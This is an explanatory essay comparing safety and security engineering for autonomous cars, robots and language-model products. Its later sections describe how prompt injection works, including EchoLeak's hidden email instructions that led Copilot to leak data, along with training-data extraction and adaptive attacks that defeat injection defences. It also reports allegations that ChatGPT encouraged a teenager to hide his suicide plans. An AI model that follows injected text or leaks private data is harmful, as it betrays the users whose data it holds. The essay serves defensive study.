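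On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The SUV was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. It was travelling at about 45 mph on a mapped route, and the road was dry and lit, so the SUV was within the limits Uber had set. The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

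The NTSB reconstructed how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
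| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

The sensors therefore detected her in good time. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

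At 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV was travelling at 44.8 mph (20 metres per second) and was about 74 metres from the point of collision. To stop in that distance, it had to slow by about 2.7 metres per second every second, which is fairly ordinary braking. When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV had to slow by more than 8 metres per second every second to stop in time, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7.

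Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the vehicle was programmed only to sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, which might have acted as a backup.

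The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip. The investigators thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. They also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

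Uber's design made one person the main protection against software errors, so it is not enough to ask whether the software or the operator failed. The changes Uber made afterwards support this, because they altered the design and did not replace a broken part. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also kept Volvo's safety systems on. However, Uber's software was a 2018 prototype, so its mistakes are not evidence about how today's robotaxis drive.

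### How close and how fast a robot may move

The traditional way to make an industrial robot safe is to put a fence around it and stop the robot when someone opens the gate. A robot that shares a workspace with people needs another method. *ISO/TS 15066* (2016), a technical specification for such robots, describes several. The 2025 edition of *ISO 10218*, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes much of that specification's content. Two of the methods use limits that an engineer can calculate.

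In the first, called speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far away a person is, and the robot slows or stops before the two can touch. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

where v_h is the speed of the person towards the robot and v_r the speed of the robot towards the person. T_r is the time the robot takes to react, and T_s is the time it then takes to stop. B is the distance it travels while stopping, and C is a margin for sensor error and for a reaching arm that the sensors have not yet picked up.

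Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second, a standard assumption for walking speed, while the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres, and the arm covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the minimum distance between them is about 1.1 metres. If the arm moves at half the speed and brakes equally hard, the distance falls to about 0.7 metres. Most of the distance is what the person walks before the arm stops, so an arm that stops sooner can work closer to people.

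The second method, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people but limits how hard. The limits in *ISO/TS 15066* depend on the part of the body. For both the hand and the chest, the limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object, when the robot presses the person against something. The limit is twice as high in a brief impact, where the person can move away. For the face, the limit is 65 newtons, and it is no higher for brief impacts.

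An engineer can turn a force limit F into a speed limit with the formula v = F/√(μk), where k is the stiffness of the body part and μ = mM/(m + M) combines the body part's mass m with the effective mass M of the moving robot. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the specification's values give a maximum of about 1.4 metres per second against a hand and 0.6 against a chest. The force limit is the same for both, but the speed limit is higher for the hand because it is light and moves away more easily than the chest, which has the weight of the trunk behind it.

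Separation monitoring depends more on perception than force limiting does. It can fail if the sensors miss the person or if, as in Tempe, the software misinterprets what they detect. Force limiting works even if the robot can't identify what it has touched, but it doesn't make every task safe. A robot holding a knife can cut someone with very little force, so engineers have to include the tool and the object in the analysis. The force limits are also meant for adults at work, so they may not protect a toddler who is bumped by a robot at home.

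Nobody has a comparable formula for a language model's advice. A developer can measure how often the model's answers are wrong, but the same wrong answer may be harmless to one reader and seriously harm another.

### False information

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, August 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet because he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide is poisonous when it builds up in the body. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed hallucinations, and spent about three weeks there.

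The physicians never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know what answer he got. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5, an older version, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, so a similar answer to the patient might have been correct for cleaning products but wrong for food. A developer who checked only whether each sentence was true could have missed the danger.

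The report covers only one patient, so it can't establish how common such poisonings are, but it shows how little evidence the process leaves. The investigators in Tempe could reconstruct the last 5.6 seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data, whereas the physicians had to infer three months of events from the patient's account and his blood tests.

False advice can also harm people by persuading them to do nothing. A Florida pastor alleges in a lawsuit that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

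### A person in crisis

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. Under strict liability, they do not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

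The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed information about suicide and encouraged him to keep his plans from his family. According to Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, the complaint also states that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that the conversations continued. If that is true, OpenAI's system detected the danger but had no adequate response to it, as happened in Tempe.

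OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the suit, it blames Raine's misuse of the product, points out that its terms prohibit users from seeking advice about suicide, and says that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). According to Orlins, OpenAI also claims that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards by saying he was building a character for a story. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to act.

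So far the courts have only organised the litigation and have not decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Raine is among the coordinated cases (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). In August another judge appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against the company on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

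Whatever the courts decide about liability, misuse is a weak defence in safety engineering. Designers of machinery have to consider misuse that they can reasonably foresee, such as a worker reaching past a guard to clear a jam. Designers of a chatbot with a very large number of users can foresee that some will be suicidal and that some will present a real question as fiction. Their hazard analysis therefore has to cover such users, though this doesn't prove that a particular safeguard would have saved Raine.

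### Correct information that people misapply

A language model may be able to give the right answer and still fail to help. Bean, Rocher and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, which they summarise in the press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Working with doctors, they wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to imagine having the symptoms at home, identify the likely condition and choose what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital.

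In the trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,298 participants in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their own choice, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. The last group was the control and could, for example, use an ordinary internet search.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the three models, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. Participants using the same models identified them in only about a third of cases. They chose the right action in less than 44 per cent, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. Neither result was better than the control group's.

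The gap is much smaller for the choice of action, because the models alone chose correctly in only about 56 per cent of cases. Poor advice therefore explains part of the users' result. But the researchers also found that participants often did not know which details to give, and that the models' answers mixed good recommendations with bad ones. In some conversations the model named a relevant condition, but the participant left it out of the final answer.

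The participants read about invented patients, so the trial measured decisions rather than injuries, and someone with a real headache might ask more questions. The three models are also old, dating from spring 2024, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app within days of the trial's publication in February 2026. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher score on medical questions would not show this, because the models in the trial already scored well on their own.

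A more recent study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), had 46 physicians make 736 paired decisions about skin conditions with help from a model. The invitation did not tell them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when they should not have. Physicians are better placed than patients to notice a bad answer, so the gain in accuracy may not carry over to the public. The false reliance is more worrying because it occurred even among people with medical training.

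### Why a general-purpose model is harder to analyse

Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in critical systems, set out the usual steps of safety engineering in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). Engineers first describe the environment in which a system will work and what it must do there. They then look for hazards, write safety requirements to deal with them, and check that the requirements cover every hazard. They specify the design in detail only after these steps, and then verify that the finished system meets the requirements. Finally, they assemble the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough to use.

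Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in checking the requirements against the hazards, not to later verification. This suggests the early steps need the most care. They are also the steps the developer of a general-purpose model is least able to carry out, because the developer doesn't know where people will use the model.

A language model's uses are open-ended. Uber could list the roads its cars would use, but a chatbot may get a question about salt from a chemistry student, a cook or a man planning a diet. A developer can test thousands of questions without knowing whether they include the dangerous ones. The harm also depends on who is asking, since the same sentence may come from someone writing a novel or someone in danger. Members of the public also lack the training that pilots and plant operators have.

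Experts also disagree about which language model outputs are harmful, whereas road engineers agree that hitting a pedestrian is a harm. Some clinicians would want a chatbot to tell a drug user which combinations are most likely to kill, because the person may take drugs anyway. Others would see the same answer as encouragement. A refusal may be safe for one user but leave another without help.

In a lawsuit from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to stop her epilepsy medicine over about 25 days, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. She died in February 2026, and OpenAI has yet to answer the claims in court. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has lower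 authority. The family's lawyers argue that advice on prescription drugs needed a limit as firm as the one on copyrighted text.

A firm limit would have stopped the alleged plan, but depending on its wording, it might also prevent a chatbot from warning someone not to quit a medicine suddenly. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, so adopting or rejecting such a limit would affect many of them.

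Specialists even disagree about which harms the analysis should cover. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the safety commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul for concentrating on extreme risks from malicious users. They want the analysis to include unemployment, poor work by systems that are only fairly good, and the spread of mediocre information. These harms are plausible, but they build up across a whole society, and an engineer would probably struggle to trace them to a single answer.

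### A pharmacy assistant

One response to these difficulties is to analyse the product instead of the model. Bloomfield and Rushby note that American aviation authorities certify aircraft, engines and propellers but do not certify software separately, because its safety depends on what it does in a particular aircraft. They conclude that when a model is general-purpose, the developers of each application must carry out the early steps of the analysis. This argument is strong for narrow products, but a company that offers a general chatbot directly to the public must still carry out those steps, because it is also the application developer.

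Consider an assistant on a pharmacy's website, built on a general-purpose model. Its domain is adults asking about non-prescription medicines for themselves. It may discuss only products that the pharmacy sells, using the approved leaflet for each, and a pharmacist is available to take over. It does not diagnose illnesses or advise on changing a prescription. With these limits, an engineer can start to list hazards and requirements:

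| Hazard | Possible harm | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a wrong dose | The customer takes too much | Show doses only as exact text from the leaflet |
| Two products contain the same ingredient | The customer takes a double dose | Add up ingredients across all the products the customer uses |
| A product reacts with a prescribed medicine | Bleeding or another serious reaction | Ask about other medicines and refer risky combinations to the pharmacist |
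| The medicine is for a child or a pregnant woman | An adult dose harms someone outside the domain | Ask who will take it and refer these cases |
| The symptoms suggest an emergency | The customer treats a heart attack as indigestion | Check for warning signs and direct the customer to emergency services |
| The customer is in crisis | An answer about medicines helps with self-harm | Bring in a person and give details of crisis services |

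The second hazard is easy to miss because every answer can be correct. Paracetamol leaflets commonly allow an adult up to eight 500-milligram tablets a day, or 4,000 milligrams. A cold remedy with the same amount of paracetamol in each capsule may have the same limit. A customer who asks about the two products separately and follows both answers could take up to 8,000 milligrams a day, which can damage the liver. This resembles a system failure in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, and a test that checks each answer separately would not find it.

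The requirements also affect the design. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard, a simpler and more trustworthy component that checks an unreliable one while it runs. They say that relying on adjustments to the model itself is like "the fox guarding the henhouse". A guard that compared the numbers in an answer with the leaflet would catch "ten tablets" but might miss "have another couple if it still hurts". In a safer design, the model only identifies the product and the question, and ordinary software displays the relevant passage.

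Safety measures can create hazards of their own. If the assistant refers too many customers, they may wait an hour for the pharmacist, and some will give up and guess. The pharmacy then needs a limit on waiting times or more staff, and the engineer has to go through the list again. The engineer also has to consider what happens at night, when no pharmacist is on duty.

The pharmacy assistant's domain is narrower than a general chatbot's, but its boundary is harder to enforce than a car's. Uber's software could compare its surroundings with a map before it engaged. The assistant can only learn that a customer is pregnant if she tells it, and she may not know yet or may not think it matters. The results of the trial by Bean and colleagues are a reason for the assistant to ask direct questions, and for the pharmacy to test it with real customers as well as prepared cases.

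Some hazards will lie outside the conversation. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied a hazard analysis method to a machine-learning system for monitoring prescription drugs and found previously unrecognised hazards in its social setting. In the pharmacy, the manager might see how many questions the assistant answers and cut the hours of the pharmacist, on whom half the entries in the table depend.

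## What has to be protected from attackers in each kind of system?

The pharmacy's list of hazards covers mistakes but not deliberate attacks. An attacker might want to read what customers ask about their health (an attack on confidentiality), change the leaflets so that the assistant shows a wrong dose (integrity), or overload the website so that nobody can use it (availability). Security engineers begin by listing the system's assets, which are the things an attacker could steal, alter or disable, and the ways an attacker could reach them.

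| System | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Ways in | Worst consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only language model | Conversations, training text, the model's own files | The developer's instructions, training data | The chat service | Users' messages, documents the model reads, training data, company servers | Private conversations leak, or an attacker chooses the advice that many people receive |
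| Agent | Also the emails, files and passwords it can read | Also the actions it takes | Also the accounts and tools it works with | Also web pages, incoming emails and results from tools | An attacker uses the owner's authority to steal data, delete files or spend money |
| Autonomous vehicle | Camera recordings, location history | Steering and braking commands, sensor readings, software | Brakes, steering, sensors | Wireless connections, update servers, service sockets, road signs, false signals | A crash, possibly in many vehicles at once |
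| Robot | Recordings of homes and factories | Movement commands, speed and force limits | Motors, sensors, emergency stop | Wireless connections, control apps, the maker's servers | Injury to someone within reach |

In vehicles and robots, the integrity and availability of control come first, because losing either can injure someone within seconds. A car on a motorway is dangerous if a stranger can operate its brakes or if the brakes don't respond at all. When a text-only chatbot goes offline, most of its users just have to wait. Confidentiality matters more for chatbots, because people tell them about their illnesses, marriages and employers. So does the integrity of the developer's instructions, because anyone who can change them can influence every later answer.

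Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count "denial-of-wallet" attacks as attacks on availability. In these, an attacker makes a model do so much expensive work that its owner may not be able to afford to keep it running. The survey also adds security goals that the classical three (confidentiality, integrity and availability) don't express well, such as preventing an agent from doing more than its user intended.

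The ranking depends on how people use a system, so it can be wrong for any of the machines in the table. In April 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared recordings from customers' car cameras with one another between 2019 and 2022, some of them showing people in private situations. The cars drove normally, so a security team concerned only with control would have found nothing wrong. If an ambulance service uses a text-only language model to summarise emergency calls, a false or missing summary could lead to a death, so integrity and availability matter more than secrecy.

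### Taking control of a car or a robot

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist from *Wired* drove it on a highway in St. Louis. From Miller's house, about ten miles away, they disabled the transmission, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. They later disabled its brakes in a car park, where it slid into a ditch. The journalist had agreed to take part, and nobody was hurt.

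Miller and Valasek got in through the entertainment system, which had its own mobile connection and an indirect link to the network that carries commands to the engine and brakes. Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days of the *Wired* article. Sprint, the mobile carrier, blocked the attack on its network, which protected the cars without any action by their owners. The software repair was slower, because owners had to install it from a USB drive or visit a dealer.

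Many newer cars can download software repairs, which makes a response like this much faster. But the download channel must also be protected, because an attacker who controls it could reach a whole fleet. Unlike worn brakes, which usually fail in one car at a time, a flaw in shared software is present in every car that runs it. The estimate for the two cooling pumps was misleading for the same reason, since it assumed that they fail independently.

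In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed similar vulnerabilities in several robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including its Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. Someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, and a compromised robot could then attack others nearby. The robots shared the same built-in secret keys, so anyone who learned the keys from one robot could use them on the rest. The researchers said that Unitree had stopped answering their private reports. After the disclosure, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers.

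An intruder who controls a walking robot can make it hit someone and can also look through its cameras. Even without an intruder, a robot may send data to people its owner doesn't know about. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security firm Alias Robotics and his colleagues reported in 2025 that the G1 robot sent information about its condition to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner.

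An attacker can also mislead a vehicle without getting into its computers. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee slightly altered a 35 mph speed limit sign. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85, and the car began to accelerate. Other researchers have used false signals to make laser sensors detect obstacles that didn't exist or miss real ones. The car may then brake for nothing and cause a collision behind it, or drive into an obstacle it missed.

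Encryption can't prevent this, because the false information reaches the camera as ordinary light. Engineers instead look for contradictions, for example by comparing a sign with the speed limit on a map, or the camera's view with radar. McAfee found that a newer version of the camera did not make the same mistake. In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues reported the results of testing published attacks on sign recognition in commercial cars. A few attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than earlier research suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have read it, so hiding it a moment later has little effect.

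### Commands and data

A language model has a related problem, because its job is to read text that other people wrote. Most software can keep such text separate from its own commands. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname. If the programmer pastes whatever the customer types into a database command, a customer can type part of a command instead of a name and change what the database does. This is called SQL injection, after the language used for database commands. The website can prevent it by sending the command first, with a gap for the name, and then sending the name separately. By then the command is fixed, so the database treats anything in the gap as a name.

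A language model has no such gap. A product built on one typically joins the developer's instructions *d*, the user's request *u* and any retrieved document *r* into a single sequence. The model then calculates

P(next token | *d*, *u*, *r*)

where a token is a word or part of a word. An instruction in *r* can affect this probability in the same way as an instruction in *d*. Developers do mark where each part begins and train the model to give their own instructions priority. But this training makes the model likely to follow the right instructions, whereas the database cannot treat the name as a command at all.

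Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The attacker is usually a third party who wrote something the model will read, whereas in a jailbreak the attacker is the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two attacks can mislead people into expecting a similar fix. It lists several defences, such as detecting attacks and highlighting which text is data, but objects that they all impose a distinction between data and instructions that the technology does not make. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC as saying that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

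The NCSC recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. For example, an email assistant may be allowed to open its owner's files. If it follows instructions in a stranger's email, the stranger can use that access.

The damage from an injection therefore depends on what the model is allowed to do. In their survey of agents, Qi and colleagues point out that an injection which only produces misleading text in a chatbot can make an agent run unauthorised code or take irreversible actions. To judge how serious an injection would be, an engineer has to look at the product's permissions as well as the model.

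### Three ways for private data to get out

Language-model products can leak private data through faults as well as through prompt injection. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* says the first message of a new conversation may also have been visible to someone else. For 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period, the fault may have exposed names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of a credit card. It did not expose full card numbers, and OpenAI believes very few people's data reached anyone else.

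No attacker was involved. ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a temporary store and reused their connections to it. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could remain in the connection and go to the next request. The flaw was in an open-source library that OpenAI used. That night OpenAI made a change to its servers that unintentionally caused many more cancellations, which made a rare error more common. Avižienis and colleagues would call both the flaw and the change non-malicious faults.

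OpenAI sent a fix to the library's maintainers, added checks that the stored data belonged to the user requesting it, and notified the people affected. It restored the service, except for a few hours of conversation history. OpenAI had taken ChatGPT offline, temporarily giving up availability to protect confidentiality. An online shop using the same library could have had the same breach, because the breach had nothing to do with how language models work.

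A language model can memorise training text, which attackers may then extract. In November 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr showed that a simple trick made ChatGPT repeat passages of its training data word for word. For about $200 in fees, the team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, including people's contact details. The researchers could extract the passages only because training had stored them in the model itself. OpenAI blocked the trick, but this did not remove the text from the model.

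*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing duplicate passages before training makes memorisation less likely. Natanzi and Tang count rare passages, as well as duplicated ones, among those most exposed to extraction, so removing duplicates can't solve the whole problem. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which attempts to tell whether a particular record was in the training data did barely better than guessing in most settings. An attacker may therefore find it hard to learn whether one person's record was used, but still be able to recover other text in full.

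Extraction still works on some newer models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported in January 2026 that they had extracted most of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 without a jailbreak. A published novel is not secret, so the result matters more for copyright than confidentiality, but it shows that commercial models can store long passages.

EchoLeak was a prompt injection vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could email an employee hidden instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, its answer could send confidential information to the outsider. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the employee did not have to click on anything. The attack could have exposed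 information from any message or file that Copilot could read for that employee.

Aim Security's demonstration got past Microsoft's detector for injected instructions, its filter for outside links and its limit on which websites an answer could load content from. Microsoft fully fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before it was made public in June, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Security gave the severity score as 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, while Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw against its customers.

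EchoLeak may be the first known prompt injection attack to take data out of a production AI system without the victim clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral call it the first of any kind, but *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, which also used a malicious email but needed the victim to click a link. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another one-click flaw in June 2026, and TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports that it could have exposed an employee's inbox and stored files. Microsoft fixed each flaw, but the underlying weakness remained.

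Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that these leaks recur because a system is exposed to them whenever it combines access to private data, text from untrusted people and a way to send information out. He had already seen similar attacks on about a dozen products. An office assistant is useful largely because it has the first two, so blocking the third often reduces its usefulness least.

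### Access limits, isolation, signatures and filters

The main defences are much the same for all of these systems, but they protect different things in each.

| Defence | In a vehicle or robot | In a language-model product | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Only authorised devices can send commands | The assistant can open only the files a task needs | Misuse of the access that remains |
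| Isolation | A barrier separates the entertainment system from the brakes | The part that reads outside email cannot reach private files | Attacks through connections that the designers had to keep |
| Signed updates | The machine rejects software without the maker's signature | The operator checks that nobody has replaced the model's files | Mistakes in genuine software, and malicious text that the model reads |
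| Filtering | Software rejects implausible sensor readings | A program blocks suspicious input or secret output | Anything the filter does not recognise |

To sign an update *m*, a manufacturer computes a signature *s* = Sign(*m*, *k*) with a private key *k*. The vehicle runs Verify(*m*, *s*, *p*) with the matching public key *p* and installs the update only if the check succeeds. The public key can check signatures but not create them, so the vehicle doesn't need the manufacturer's secret, whereas Alice and Bob both needed the same secret for their authentication code. An intruder who took one car apart would find only *p*. The keys in one Unitree robot, by contrast, were useful against others. Signatures would also have made the attack on the Jeep harder, because one of the Jeep's components accepted altered software without checking where it came from.

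Signatures do little against prompt injection. The email in the EchoLeak demonstration was a real email that arrived through the proper channel, so a signature could at most have confirmed who sent it. Access limits and isolation are more useful, but they make a product less capable, and a sales assistant that can't read customers' emails may not be worth having. Reddy and Gujral note that preventing Copilot from using outside emails would restore a security boundary but would also make it ignore some relevant information.

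Companies therefore combine several defences. Microsoft (2025) lists stronger instructions to the model, a technique called Spotlighting that helps it separate trusted from untrusted text, tools that detect attacks, limits on data access, requests for the user's consent, and fixed rules that block known ways of sending data out. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which usually work, from deterministic ones, which apply the same rule every time.

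The difference matters most when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a detector stops 99 per cent of malicious messages and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63 per cent after 100 attempts and more than 99 per cent after 500. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker can learn from each failure, so the true chance may be higher.

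### Defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers have often tested defences with a fixed list of known attacks, which leaves out attackers' ability to learn from earlier attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Some attackers were programs and others were people, including more than 500 in an online competition. They proposed an attack, observed the result and used it to improve the next attempt. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although success rates in most of the original evaluations were close to zero.

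The 12 defences included Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still acts on it. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1 per cent of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95 per cent. The researchers gave the attackers ample computing power and did not try to measure how much effort a criminal would need to defeat each defence. Their results show that the defences can fail, but not how often they would fail in everyday use.

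More recent tests have found the same gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that did well against fixed attacks let through as many as 50 per cent of adaptive ones. That test used a small model, Qwen3-4B, but larger models are also vulnerable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to try to extract secrets placed in a model's instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret with their default safety settings on.

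The same paper tested nine combinations of defences with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence for that task. It is less reassuring for an office assistant, because a program can search an answer for a known password but can't easily tell which sentence in an email is confidential.

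Newer models are better at resisting known attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks from a large public competition now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker from 16 agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts.

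The test used 100 invented tasks, each involving software tools. In one, a user asks for a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the model record health measurements instead. An attack succeeded only if the model used the tool the attacker wanted, with almost exactly the details the attacker wanted. The table shows how many tasks each model completed without an attack succeeding when Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker.

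| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Argon resisted far more attacks than the other models, but an attacker with enough attempts still succeeded on about a third of the tasks. Weaker Gemini models attacking Argon almost never succeeded within 150 attempts, so a developer who had tested it only with them might have concluded that the problem was solved. A defence that passes this year's tests may fail when better attacking models become available.

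These percentages may not match the risk to a customer. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google places outside its Gemini models. They also chose mostly harmless actions as the attacker's goals, to test whether a model keeps to the user's request rather than whether it recognises danger. A model might resist an instruction to steal a password more firmly. The attackers also received a score after every attempt, whereas a stranger who emails somebody else's assistant may learn nothing from a failure, though a determined attacker could get feedback by practising on their own copy of the product.

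In a separate test, the researchers left the outside defences on. The attacker, GLM-5.3, had at most 25 attempts at each of 80 scenarios and succeeded in 6 of them against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the defences didn't stop every attack. The lower figure doesn't show how much they helped, because the attacker, the tasks and the number of attempts all differed from the main experiment.

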